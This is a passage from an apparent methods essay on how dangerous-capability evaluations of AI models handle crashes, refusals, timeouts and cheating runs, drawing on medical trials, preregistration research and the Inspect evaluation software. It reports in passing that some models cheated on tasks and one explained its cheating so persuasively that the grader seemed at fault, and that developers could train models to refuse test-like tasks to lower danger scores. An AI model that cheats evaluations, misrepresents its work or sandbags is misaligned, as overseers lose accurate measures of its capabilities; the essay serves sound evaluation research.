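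Karch accepts that researchers must correct or remove data that are wrong, such as a reaction time too short for any human. But they can't treat a value as wrong merely because it is far from the others. For an evaluator, a logged network failure is a much better reason to set a run aside than a surprising score. Even then, as the previous section explained, network failures may affect more failed runs than successful ones.

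Research on fear conditioning is a closer parallel to discarding failed evaluation runs. In these experiments, people learn to associate a signal with something unpleasant. *Navigating the garden of forking paths for data exclusions* describes how researchers commonly exclude "non-learners", participants who don't seem to have learned the association, although the field has no agreed definition of the term. This makes some sense, because someone who never learned to fear the signal can't show how fear fades. But learning is also what these experiments measure, so the exclusion depends on the outcome. Evaluators do the same when they discard runs in which the model "didn't understand the task", since understanding the task may be part of the ability they want to measure.

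### Why medical trials count everyone

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups are alike at the start. In an intention-to-treat analysis, researchers count every patient in their original group, even those who later stop taking their pills, switch to another drug or move away.

Suppose half of all patients with an illness recover, and a new drug doesn't change that. Researchers give the drug to 100 patients and a placebo to another 100, and 50 recover in each group. Because of the drug's side effects, 20 of the sickest patients stop taking it, and none of them recovers. If the researchers exclude these 20 for not completing the treatment, the recovery rate in the drug group rises from 50% to 62.5% (50 of 80), while the rate in the placebo group stays at 50%. A useless drug then appears to work. Randomisation made the groups comparable,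 but excluding patients afterwards can make them differ.

Researchers adopted the method for this reason, but it measures the effect of prescribing a drug, which is weaker than the effect of taking it if many patients stop. Underestimating the effect is cautious when researchers hope to show a benefit, but not when they are looking for harm. If a drug injures 10% of the people who take it and half of the group never takes it, the injury rate in an intention-to-treat analysis will be about 5%. Researchers also still have to make an assumption about the outcome of any patient who has disappeared.

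In *The effects of excluding patients from the analysis in randomised controlled trials*, Nüesch, Trelle and colleagues (2009) examined 14 meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials. These covered 167 trials of treatments for osteoarthritis of the hip or knee, all of which used pain reported by patients as an outcome. Nüesch and colleagues concluded that excluding patients often biases the estimated effect of a treatment, and that the size and direction of the bias are unpredictable. Trials that exclude patients may differ from other trials in further ways, and all of these trials concerned one disease, so the finding may not hold to the same degree elsewhere. But if the direction is unpredictable, readers can't correct for exclusions by lowering every estimate a little. They need the result with all patients included, and Nüesch and colleagues recommend that trial reports always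 give it.

### Deciding what a dropout means

Even when a trial's analysis includes every patient, researchers still have to decide what to measure. If a patient in a pain trial starts taking extra painkillers, the final pain score is a real measurement, but it no longer reflects the trial drug alone. Drug regulators and companies addressed this problem in a guideline called E9(R1), which the International Council for Harmonisation adopted in 2019. Under it, researchers should define precisely, before the trial, the quantity they want to estimate, called the estimand. The definition must include how they will treat intercurrent events, which are things that happen after treatment starts and change what the outcome means or whether it exists. The guideline describes five strategies for this. The right-hand column below applies them to a model that refuses to continue partway through a run.

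| Strategy | A patient takes extra painkillers | A model refuses partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the final pain score anyway | Keep the score the run ended with |
| Composite | Count the extra painkillers as a failure of the treatment | Count any refusal as a failure, even if the work so far would have earned a pass |
| Hypothetical | Estimate the pain score without the extra painkillers | Estimate the score if the model had not refused |
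| While on treatment | Use the pain scores up to that point | Score the progress made before the refusal |
| Principal stratum | Study patients who would not need extra painkillers under either treatment | Study tasks that none of the compared models would refuse |

These strategies suit different questions, so two evaluators can report different numbers from the same runs and both be right. An evaluator who wants to know how the released product behaves for ordinary users can keep each run's final score. Ruling out a capability usually calls for the hypothetical strategy, because a determined attacker may get around the refusal. That strategy is also the hardest to carry out, since it requires estimating something that didn't happen.

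METR's three time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol make more sense in these terms. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model passes without cheating, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets a passing score by any means. Excluding those runs comes closest to estimating how the model would have done if it hadn't cheated.

The guideline also distinguishes intercurrent events from missing data. In an evaluation, a refusal is an intercurrent event, and the evaluator has to decide what it means. If a run finishes normally but a full disk destroys its score, the score is missing data, since the evaluator knows what it would have meant. Evaluators who record both cases as "errors" lose this distinction.

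### Trials of people working with AI

Most of this carries over directly to human uplift trials, which test whether people do better at a dangerous task, or a safe stand-in for one, with help from an AI model. Researchers randomly give some participants access to the model and let the others use only ordinary resources, such as an internet search. Like patients, participants drop out and break the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists withdrawals among the threats to such trials. It also lists threats that drug trials don't have, such as participants without access secretly using a chatbot, or the developer updating the model halfway through the study. These trials have no common standards yet, and the paper proposes 33 guidelines.

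Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group, and 6 people with AI (8%) complete a difficult laboratory procedure compared with 3 without it (4%). AI doubles the success rate. If 5 people with AI and 15 without it gave up early, and the researchers analyse only those who stayed, the rates become 6 of 70 (8.6%) and 3 of 60 (5%). AI now seems to raise the success rate by only about 70%. People who struggle without help may well be the most likely to quit, and leaving them out makes the group without AI look more capable than it was and the model look less dangerous.

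Counting the people who left as failures correctly measures how many complete the procedure within the trial, but it is a guess about what they could have done with more patience. In this example, if 3 of the 15 who left the group without AI would eventually have succeeded, both groups would have had 6 successes and there would be no uplift. When successes are this rare, researchers need to follow up with the people who leave, or at least record why they left and how far they had got.

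Some participants assigned to work without AI may use it secretly, and an intention-to-treat analysis still counts them in the group without access. If a fifth of that group uses AI and gets the full benefit, its success rate rises from 4% to 4.8%, and the apparent uplift shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.2. Researchers could instead count only those who followed the rules, which medicine calls a per-protocol analysis. But the rule-breakers may be the most resourceful people in the group, so removing them could make the uplift look too large. For a safety decision, it makes sense to report both analyses and to be wary of a reassuring result that appears only when the rule-breakers are included.

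An intention-to-treat analysis includes participants whose AI model refused to help, because refusals are part of what their group received, not a form of dropout. If these participants were removed, the two groups would no longer be comparable, since those who remained perhaps asked milder questions. Researchers who want to know what would happen once someone got past the safeguards should instead give participants a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

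### Where the comparison breaks down

Psychology's reforms were a response to researchers who wanted to find an effect, but a developer hoping to release a model may prefer to find none, so a precaution that suits psychology can be unsafe here. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, ten times stricter than the usual 5%. The stricter level protects well against false alarms, but it would cut a trial's chance of detecting a certain uplift from 80% to about 50%. Anyone who then read "no significant uplift" as "no uplift" would miss the danger about half the time. The paper also stresses effect sizes and confidence intervals over a simple verdict of significant or not, which partly answers this worry because a wide interval shows that a large uplift is still possible.

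Carelessly losing half of a study's participants at random cuts an 80% chance of detecting an effect to about 50%. That hurts a psychologist who hopes to find an effect, but it helps a developer who wants to report no significant difference.

Some of the remedies work regardless of which result a researcher wants. Simmons and colleagues proposed that anyone who eliminates observations should also report the result with those observations included. Readers can then see how much the exclusions changed the result, whether a psychologist removed inconvenient participants or a developer removed successful runs.

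Model runs are also much cheaper to repeat than experiments on people. The cost of recruiting and paying people limits how many versions of a study a psychologist can try, while another trial with an AI model may take seconds and cost cents (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The test covered 2,430 combinations of choices, including the model, the wording and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick almost any conclusion and even find several models whose results supported it.

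Because repeating a test is often cheap, honest evaluators who realise that they chose an exclusion rule after seeing the scores can also write the rule down and run the whole test again. Psychologists rarely have this option. Simmons and colleagues recommended exact replication for doubtful analyses but admitted that it was costly. Evaluators who rerun a test have to fix a plan beforehand under which the new runs either replace the old ones or are reported alongside them. In one of Simmons and colleagues' simulations, a researcher started with 10 people per group, added one per group at a time up to 50, and stopped as soon as the result was significant, which produced a false positive 22% of the time. An evaluator who keeps adding runs until the score looks right has the same problem. Some dangerous capability runs are also expensive. Vaccaro's figures of seconds and cents are for short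 exchanges with a model, and a run that lasts 12 hours or uses millions of tokens is harder to repeat.

An evaluator can often restart a failed run from the same state with the broken tool fixed, and the model normally has no memory of the first attempt. Doctors can't restart a patient's trial to see what would have happened without the side effects, so medical statisticians have to estimate some outcomes that an evaluator can observe. Cursor, for example, reran a test after blocking access to the fixes that models had been looking up. The evaluator still has to choose which runs to repair, and repairing only failures pushes the score up.

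Finally, many capability evaluations have no comparison group. In a randomised trial, an error that affects both groups equally may largely cancel out. If reviewers discard a fifth of the successes in each group and no failures, the odds of success fall by the same factor in both, so the odds ratio stays correct. An evaluator who compares one model's score with a fixed threshold doesn't have this protection. Discarding successes lowers the score but not the threshold, so an evaluator who consistently doubts successes can put a dangerous model below the threshold even if they treat every model the same way.

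## Writing the exclusion rules before the test

An evaluator who decides how to treat crashes, refusals and cheating before seeing any scores can't choose the rules for their effect on the result. The rules may still be poor, but they will be the same whether the model turns out weak or strong. This protection requires the evaluator to settle more than the exclusion rules in advance.

### What to settle in advance

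Vaccaro lists 31 choices, from which model to test to which results to report, that a researcher running experiments with AI agents can adjust until the results look right. Several directly affect anomalous runs, including whether to retry, exclude or fill in refusals, what counts as a valid response, and which runs to remove as outliers. Even seemingly trivial choices can matter, such as how many requests to send at once, because sending too many can hit the provider's rate limit and cause crashes. Vaccaro focuses mainly on behavioural experiments, in which models play economic games or respond to moral dilemmas, but an evaluator running a hacking test faces nearly all the same choices.

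Vaccaro's anchoring simulation, described in the previous section, suggests how much these choices matter together. It combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers (keep or remove), for a total of 2,430 combinations. On an index where zero means no anchoring and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. Vaccaro gives no separate figure for outlier handling, so its share of that spread is unknown. Fixing the outlier rule in advance would still have left 1,215 combinations to choose from. An evaluator who preregisters only the exclusion rules keeps a similar amount of freedom.

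Researchers who use Vaccaro's preregistration template record the exact model version, the settings, the full wording of every prompt, and the limits on tokens, time and retries. They decide beforehand whether to exclude malformed, refused or filtered responses, retry them, replace them with estimated values or count them as a separate category. They also state how many prompts and models they tried while preparing the experiment. Otherwise, a researcher could try fifteen prompts, register the one that worked and present the result as a successful prediction. Researchers can still lie about what they tried, but Vaccaro argues that a dated record makes lying riskier.

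A dangerous capability evaluation also needs a rule for turning the score into a conclusion. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends registering the decision criteria before anyone decides whether to release the model. Two proposed reporting standards include preregistration among their criteria, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) and *Evaluation Cards* (2026).

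### A sample protocol

The protocol below is for a rule-out claim about hacking. Its numbers are examples that an evaluator would adjust to the tasks and the budget. The protocol produces two scores from the same runs. The main score follows common practice, and the cautious score counts most unresolved problems as successes, because missing a capability is the worse mistake for a rule-out claim.

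1. Model and scaffold. Test [exact model version] with safety filters [on or off] in [scaffold and version]. After the first test run, change the scaffold only to fix a fault under rule 5.
2. Runs. Make six runs of each of the 50 test tasks. Do not add runs after seeing a score.
3. Limits. A run times out after 12 hours or 30 million tokens, whichever comes first.
4. Retries. Let the scaffold resend a failed request up to five times. Repeat a whole run only where rule 5 allows it, and keep the transcript of every attempt.
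5. Anomalous runs. Follow the table below.
6. Reviewers. Have two people who did not build the tasks and do not work for the developer read every flagged run, mixed with a random tenth of the other passes and failures. Hide the model's name, the recorded outcome and the scores so far. A third reviewer settles disagreements.
7. Main score. Calculate the pass rate for each task and average the rates over all tasks. Calculate the cautious score in the same way.
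8. Conclusion. Claim that the model is below the threshold only if the 95% confidence intervals for both scores lie entirely below 20%. If only the main score meets this condition, call the test inconclusive.
9. Unforeseen cases. Keep the recorded outcome in the main score, count the run as a success in the cautious score, and describe the case in the report.
10. Changes. Date every change to this protocol and record who made it, why, and which scores they had seen. If they had seen any test scores, report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

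| Kind of run | What to do first | Main score | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of the machine, network or provider | Repeat up to twice | Discard if it still crashes | Success if it still crashes |
| Timeout | Let the run continue to twice the limit | Failure | Success if it passes in the extra time |
| Broken task | Fix the task and repeat all its runs, including passes | Discard the task if no fix works | Discard the task if no fix works |
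| Faulty scaffold | Fix the fault and repeat every run it could have affected | Discard if no fix works | Success if no fix works |
| Refusal | Repeat up to twice with a backup prompt chosen in advance | Discard if the model still refuses | Success if the model still refuses |
| Cheating, confirmed by the reviewers | Do not repeat | Failure | Success |
| Odd transcript | Send to the reviewers | The reviewers' verdict | Success if any reviewer thinks the model may have succeeded |

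Suppose the 300 runs include 30 genuine passes, 237 ordinary failures, 12 runs that kept crashing, 6 in which the model kept refusing and 15 in which it cheated. If the anomalous runs are spread evenly over the tasks, the main score is 30 of 282, or 10.6%, and the cautious score is 63 of 300, or 21%. The test is inconclusive. An evaluator who wants to make the rule-out claim has to get the crashed runs working and close the loopholes that the model exploited. Arguing about how to count those runs won't help, because the protocol already specifies how to count them.

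When a model cheats often, the cautious score may be too high to be a useful measure of what the model can do. METR came close to this problem with its widely differing estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the protocol, METR would have known in advance that such a result can't support a rule-out claim without other evidence, although its estimate would have been no better.

The reviewers read some ordinary runs because people who see only suspicious transcripts learn to expect a fault in each one. The random sample also lets them estimate how many anomalous runs the automatic flags missed. Hiding the outcome works only partly, since the transcript often shows whether the model got the answer. When the logs alone are enough to decide, as with most network failures, it is safer not to open the transcript.

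### Keeping development tasks separate

An evaluator can't write sensible exclusion rules without first watching the model fail a few times. A development set like METR's serves this purpose. The evaluator uses it to find bugs, pick a backup prompt for refusals, see how long runs take, and try out the wording of the rules on real transcripts. The evaluator then finalizes the protocol and starts on the test tasks.

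*Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of an AI system that writes and revises personalised content, followed this pattern. The researchers used all the cases they had already examined for diagnosis only. Before the formal test, they fixed the dataset, scoring rules and stopping conditions, and limited how many times they could modify the system. They kept all failed attempts. After seeing the test set, they could not tune a later version on it and present the new result as independent evidence.

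The separation removes a bias described earlier. Suppose two exclusion rules err only by chance. An evaluator who tries both on the test runs and reports the lower score will, on average, report a score that is too low. If the evaluator instead picks the rule that gives the lower score on the development runs, the average error on the test runs is zero, provided each rule's errors on the two sets of runs are independent. But a rule that dismisses every unusual success will lower the score on both sets, and an evaluator who picks it for its low development score will carry that bias into the test. It is therefore better to choose rules by reading development transcripts than by comparing development scores.

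The development set has to be large enough to reveal the faults. If a fault affects 5% of runs at random, an evaluator has a 36% chance of missing it in 20 development runs and a 5% chance in 60. Repeating one task 60 times isn't enough, because many faults occur only in particular tasks, and some appear only after hours of work. The set therefore needs long tasks too, and these are scarce. In 2025, METR had 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Setting aside five of them for development would have noticeably weakened the test in the range that mattered most.

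Under Vaccaro's template, the plan can also include steps that depend on development results, if researchers write down the decision rule first. For example, an evaluator could register that the time limit will double if more than a tenth of development runs time out.

### Does preregistration work?

The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication, which meant naming their main outcome in advance. Twelve of the later trials found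 a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials might have reported success.

Because this compares two periods, other changes around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials were no less likely to use a placebo, and that drug companies were still heavily involved. But approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so the later drugs may have been less effective. Other comparisons of trials have had mixed results. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 89% of unregistered trials reported favourable findings, compared with 64% of registered ones, though only 35 trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published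 trials*, on new cancer drugs, found that registered and unregistered trials were equally likely to favour the drug.

The contrast in psychology is even larger. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 44% of 71 registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary articles. They think a plausible reason is that registered reports reduce false positives, the selective publication of successes, or both.

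Ordinary preregistration, in which researchers file a plan that nobody has to approve, has a weaker record. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. They expected the preregistered studies to have fewer positive results, smaller effects and fewer statistical errors, but found none of these differences. The study therefore doesn't support Vaccaro, who cites it as evidence that preregistered work reports smaller effects and more null results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples and more often explained how the researchers had chosen the sample size. The paper also cites earlier work in which 78% of preregistered studies discussed excluded data, compared with 51% of others.

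The difference between these two findings suggests that evaluators could have someone outside the team review the protocol before the test and agree to publish whatever the result, since filing a document may do little by itself. The evidence comes from fields where researchers usually want positive results. A developer may want a negative result, so if preregistration works in dangerous capability evaluations, it might lead to more alarming findings.

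*Psychology needs to get tired of winning* accepts that preregistration is a necessary improvement but argues that it leaves psychologists pursuing publishable results instead of solving problems. Even if every finding replicated, they would be accumulating unconnected results. Preregistration has the same limit in danger tests. If an evaluator preregisters perfect exclusion rules for 50 hacking puzzles that have little to do with real attacks, exclusions won't distort the score, but it will still be of little use. Writing the rule that links the score to the risk conclusion can help, because it forces the evaluator to explain why 20% on these tasks would matter.

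### When the plan has to change

New models fail in ways that nobody predicted. Few evaluators would have written a rule for a model that cheats and then explains itself so sincerely that the grader seems to be at fault, as Claude Fable 5.2 did. Rule 9 of the sample protocol sets a default for such surprises, which prevents an evaluator from quietly discarding a strange success. But if a new kind of fault affects a third of the runs, the default will make the test inconclusive, and the evaluator will have good reason to change the plan.

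Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without fully disclosing it. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies from the journal *Psychological Science* against their plans. Two followed the plan completely and one disclosed every change. The other 24 had at least one change that wasn't fully disclosed, and 12 of them had such a change in their exclusion criteria. Some researchers had added unplanned exclusions, and others didn't report planned ones. Later studies may be a little better. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that 28% of the papers it checked had either kept to their plans or disclosed all changes, though that 28% was only four papers.

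A good disclosure can be short. In one study that Claesen and colleagues quote, the researchers excluded eight people who had failed a preregistered check and four more who clearly hadn't followed the instructions. They reported that the second exclusion was unplanned and that including those four people didn't change any of the results.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, give a much longer account of their own changes. They preregistered an audit of academic papers that test language models, using a language model to classify the papers. Their list of deviations includes these:

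- They replaced the model that was to do the classifying with a different one because of cost and coverage.
- They had planned to stop and re-validate their coding scheme with two coders if agreement between the human coders on which model a paper had tested fell below 0.80, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Their check gave 0.896, so they went on. Under the registered rule, the figure was 0.681.
- An independent third person was supposed to settle disagreements between the two coders. Instead, a language model did so under the direction of one of the coders.
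- They did not report several of the registered analyses, including a planned comparison of results across many combinations of choices.

Because they disclosed the third change, readers can see how much it mattered. The audit estimated that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general from tests of particular models. Without the language model's decisions, the estimate is 50.2% using one coder's labels and 58.6% using the other's. The missed stop is also a warning for evaluators, because a rule such as "stop if more than 10% of runs crash" is useful only if someone calculates the percentage as the plan specifies and has the authority to stop the test.

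Changes do less damage when the people who make them can't see which way the result will move. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered trial with 153 novices, about half of whom had access to AI models while they attempted a series of laboratory tasks with harmless materials. On the second day, the researchers added an easier milestone to the first task because too few people were getting through. After the laboratory work ended, they cut the amount of virus needed to pass one task by 80%, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original amount. They also replaced the planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes. The report gives the reason for each change, and the researchers made the last two before they knew who had used AI.

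An independent committee of three decided who had taken part fully enough for a secondary analysis, using attendance logs and completion times without knowing which group anyone was in. With all participants included, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the others completed a cell culture task, which was not a significant difference. Without the 25 people who had missed too many sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The main analysis included everyone, so the researchers couldn't promote the more striking result after seeing it.

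Evaluators who test a single model can copy only part of this. Hong and colleagues could lower a pass mark without knowing which group would benefit, but anyone who lowers it for a single model knows that the score can only go up. An evaluator can still hide passes and failures from whoever writes the amendment and show them only the error messages and the number of runs affected. If that is impossible, the best option is to settle the new rule before making fresh runs, and to report the old results as well.

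### Short deadlines and secret plans

Planning takes time, and developers test models on tight commercial schedules. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites research suggesting that preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, though the researchers still recommended it overall. Vaccaro discusses an objection from Horton and colleagues, who see little point in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can cheaply keep trying versions until one works.

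Most of a protocol doesn't depend on the model, so an evaluator can write that part before the model arrives. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) go further and propose that researchers who use language models to label data register a plan for a model that doesn't exist yet. The researchers fix their prompts, settings and exclusion rules, describe which future models would qualify, and run the analysis on the first one released. Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks in which the true effect was zero. Seven combinations of prompt and settings had produced a false effect on the last model before they registered their plan, and six of the seven produced no false effect on the next model. Among the models they followed, the median wait for a new release was 10.3 days.

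Much of the benefit may come from repeating the test under fixed rules, which an evaluator can do with any model, rather than from using a new model. In one task, the false effect counted as present if at least 53 of 100 answers went the desired way. Random answers would reach that mark about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of false effects would disappear on any second attempt. Across all the models, 73% disappeared in this task.

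Thomas and colleagues' rule for dropping models would be unsafe in a dangerous capability evaluation. They rerun each invalid answer once before excluding it, and they drop a model altogether if more than half of its answers are invalid. This rule removed Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which gave no usable results on either task. A researcher who only needs a labelling tool can use another model, but an evaluator still has to decide whether the dropped model is dangerous.

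A standing protocol leaves only a few blanks to fill in once the model arrives, such as its version and token limit. METR already needs one to two weeks to estimate a time horizon, and completing and dating a form would add little. Review of disputed runs is harder to speed up, and a tight deadline may tempt evaluators to skip it. The protocol can allow for this by counting unreviewed runs as successes in the cautious score.

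A developer could also use a published plan to train a model for the test. The tasks are the most sensitive part, and evaluators can publish the rules without them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. But developers can exploit some rules too. If a developer knows that refusals count as failures, it can lower a danger score by training the model to refuse anything that looks like a test. This is one reason the sample protocol doesn't count refusals as failures.

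An evaluator who wants to keep the rules secret can deposit the full plan with a third party, such as a government institute, and publish only its hash, a short code calculated from the file. Changing a single character of the plan would change the code, so when the evaluator releases the plan after the test, anyone can confirm that it is the original. However, a matching hash doesn't prove that there was only one plan, because an evaluator could deposit five with different exclusion rules and later reveal whichever gave the best result. The third party therefore has to publish how many plans it received for each test. Sealing the plan also can't hide the rules from a developer that runs the test itself. In that case the people who train the model must not have access to the tasks or the rules, and an outsider has to check that they don't.

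## Crashes, timeouts and automatic retries

Evaluation software can discard or repeat a run before anyone reads the transcript. An evaluator who writes careful exclusion rules may still end up applying different ones, either from the software's defaults or from settings copied from an earlier project. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, is a good example because the institute documents what each setting does.

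### What Inspect's settings do to the score

By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error, such as a lost network connection or a crashed test environment. It keeps the finished runs, and the evaluator can rerun the others later. Evaluators are unlikely to overlook an error this way, but stopping is impractical in a test with a thousand long runs. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, which uses "sample" to mean a run, describes several alternatives.

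- Tolerating errors (`fail_on_error`). The evaluator chooses how many errors to accept, for example up to 10% of runs. Inspect shows a warning but gives the errored runs no score, so they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator.
- Retrying errored runs (`retry_on_error`). Inspect repeats an errored run up to a chosen number of times and counts only the last attempt. It does this only if the evaluator switches it on.
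- Scoring errored runs (`score_on_error`). Once any retries have run out, Inspect marks whatever the model had done before the error. The run enters the denominator, and it enters the numerator if the unfinished work passes.
- Failing on refusals (`fail_on_refusal`). Inspect normally scores a run with a refusal like any other. The score is typically zero, which UK AISI's *Fallbacks* calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". With this setting, a refusal becomes an error, and the other settings determine what happens to it.

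Inspect treats a timeout as a scored result, not an error. According to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, a run that reaches its time or token limit ends early and still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect", so it stays in the denominator.

Suppose a model makes ten runs. Three pass, four fail in the ordinary way, one times out, one crashes and one ends in a refusal.

| Settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Default | None, because the evaluation stops at the crash |
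| Tolerate errors | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Tolerate errors and score errored runs | 3 of 10 (30%), or 4 of 10 if the unfinished work passes |
| Tolerate errors and retry errored runs | 3 or 4 of 10, if the repeat finishes |
| Tolerate errors and treat refusals as errors | 3 of 8 (37.5%) |
| Tolerate errors, treat refusals as errors and retry both | 3 to 5 of 10, if both repeats finish |

Depending on the settings, the evaluator could report anything from 30% to 50%.

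Runs can also go missing during grading, which a second model does on many tasks. If the tested model answers in the wrong format, Inspect counts the answer as wrong, but if the grader's verdict is unreadable, Inspect drops the run. Dropping it is reasonable, since the tested model didn't cause the grader's mistake, but the run can then disappear from the counts. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, a model attempts one task twice, passes once, and gets an unreadable verdict the other time. Inspect's default averaging gives the task a full score and reports one scored task and no unscored ones. An evaluator has to look at the individual runs to find the missing one.

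With some recent Claude models, an evaluator can set Inspect to send any request the model declines to another Claude model and continue the run. Inspect logs each switch, but someone who reads only the pass rate won't know that a different model answered some of the requests.

### How a retry can change the result

UK AISI warns that retries carry "some risk of distribution shift", meaning the runs that count may no longer be typical of the model. It gives the example of a bug that only certain inputs trigger. Inspect retries those inputs more often, which could raise their chance of success.

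This can also happen within a single task. Suppose a model takes approach A in half of its runs and approach B in the other half. Approach A works 60% of the time and approach B 10%, so the true success rate is 35%. A bug crashes half of the runs that take approach B, and the software repeats every crashed run from the start until it finishes.

Out of 100 first attempts, 50 finish with approach A and 25 with approach B. These 75 finished runs include 30 + 2.5 = 32.5 successes, or 43.3%. Retries don't correct this, because the model chooses its approach again on each retry and the same bug still removes half of the B runs. If the bug hits approach A instead, there are 15 + 5 = 20 successes in 75 finished runs, or 26.7%. If the danger threshold is 30%, this second bug would make a model that is over the threshold look safe.

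| What happens to the crashed runs | Bug hits approach B | Bug hits approach A |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat from the start until they finish | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Discard | 43.3% | 26.7% |
| Count as failures | 32.5% | 20% |
| Count as successes | 57.5% | 45% |
| Fix the bug and resume from just before the crash | 35% | 35% |

Discarding the crashed runs has the same expected effect as repeating them, although repeating gives a narrower confidence interval around the same wrong number.

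Evaluators may not know that their software retries runs automatically. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that AI agents cause, used a program that repeated a run up to five times after any error, with a fresh seed each time, and kept only the last attempt. The researchers called this "hidden resampling". The discarded attempts might have been the ones in which the agent caused damage. The researchers limited the program to one attempt and added a check that alerts them if an update changes the setting they rely on.

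Resuming a run avoids the problem because the model keeps the approach it had chosen. If the evaluator turns on saving, Inspect saves a run's state every 500,000 tokens by default. UK AISI's *Changelog* lists a fix from 31 October 2026 that makes automatic retries of errored runs continue from the latest save. A run that crashes before its first save still restarts from the beginning, and the model may choose a different approach.

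Some runs can't resume because Inspect, for security reasons, won't restore a saved state that contains certain kinds of files, according to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*. These files include "setuid" programs, which run with their owner's privileges rather than those of whoever starts them. Hackers sometimes create such programs to take or keep control of a computer, so in a hacking test, the runs that Inspect can't resume may include some in which the model was doing well.

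### How other software handles failed runs

Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, read the code of 50 public repositories that calculate scores for AI models, in many cases for agents. None of them reported how many runs had failed, hit an error or dropped out alongside the headline score. Masters and colleagues sorted the repositories into three groups:

- 11 silently absorb serious failures into the score.
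- 31 drop failures without a visible count.
- 9 log failures somewhere, but not next to the score. Inspect is in this group, because it leaves out errored runs without a count by type when an evaluator tells it to tolerate errors.

These add up to 51 because one repository, OpenAI's simple-evals, handles failures differently in different tests. The groups are grades of severity, so they only roughly indicate what happens to a crashed run. For example, the coding tool aider is in the second group even though its benchmark counts crashed runs as failures. SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, is in the first group but removes runs that produced an empty patch (the file of code changes that the agent submits).

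Masters and colleagues also compared how four programs would treat a test environment that times out halfway through a SWE-bench task. Suppose there are *N* tasks and the model solves none of the others. The official program reports 0 of *N*. Verifiers retries the task and might report 1 of *N*. SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent leave the task out and report 0 of *N* − 1. This comparison comes from reading the code, not from running all four programs.

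Masters and colleagues chose the 50 repositories from well-known projects in several categories, not at random, and 15 of them are frameworks for training models. The audit also covers software, not published evaluations, and evaluators can count and report failures themselves even if their software doesn't. Still, anyone who copies a headline score from one of these programs will publish it without the number of failed runs.

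Masters and colleagues rescored other researchers' published results in different ways to see how much the choice of rule matters. Only one of their comparisons concerns exclusion.

| Benchmark | What they changed | Effect | Is this about exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing patches count as failures or drop out | A gap of 15.6 points between two agents shrinks to 13.3 | Yes |
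| HumanEval and GPQA | How the program runs or extracts answers | 0.6 and 1.0 points | No |
| BrowseComp | Which grader judges the answers | 4.2 points | No |
| τ-bench | What the grader checks | 16.9 points | No |
| MLE-bench | What counts as a pass | 20.9 points | No |

The largest change comes from MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions as tasks. The models pass 34.2% of the time if they only have to beat the median competitor, but 13.3% if they need a gold medal, a difference of 20.9 percentage points. Neither definition excludes any submissions. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also without excluding anything.

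The SWE-bench comparison involved two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Excluding each agent's missing submissions raises SWE-agent's score by a ninth and Agentless's by less than 1%, which narrows the gap. Whether the exclusion is fair depends on why the patches are missing. SWE-agent's software deletes the entries of some runs that crash or exceed their cost limit, and an agent that spent its whole budget without finding a fix failed the task.

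The audit is therefore good evidence that software rarely shows how many runs it left out, but it provides little evidence of how much leaving runs out usually changes a score. In the one case Masters and colleagues measured, the effect was 2.3 points.

### How computing limits change the score

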